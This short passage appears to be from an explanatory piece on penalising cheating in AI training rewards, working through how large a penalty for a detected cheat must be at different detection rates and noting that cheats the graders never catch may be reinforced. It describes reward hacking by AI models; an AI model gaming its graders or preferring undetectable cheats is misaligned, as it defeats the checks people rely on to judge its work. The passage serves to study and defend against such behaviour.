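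Reuters reports that the code treats any violation as a failure. Applying the same rule to training rewards would not be quite enough to discourage cheating. Suppose a pass earns 1 point, an honest failure earns 0, and graders catch nine cheats in ten. If a caught cheat counts only as a failure, cheating still earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than an honest attempt earns when the task is impossible.

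A detected cheat has to score lower than an honest failure. If graders catch nine in ten cheats, any penalty above about 0.11 points makes cheating the worse choice. If they catch half, the penalty must be above 1 point, and if they catch one in ten, above 9. These figures assume that all cheats are equally easy to catch. If some kinds always escape the graders, no penalty will discourage them, and training may teach the model to prefer them.
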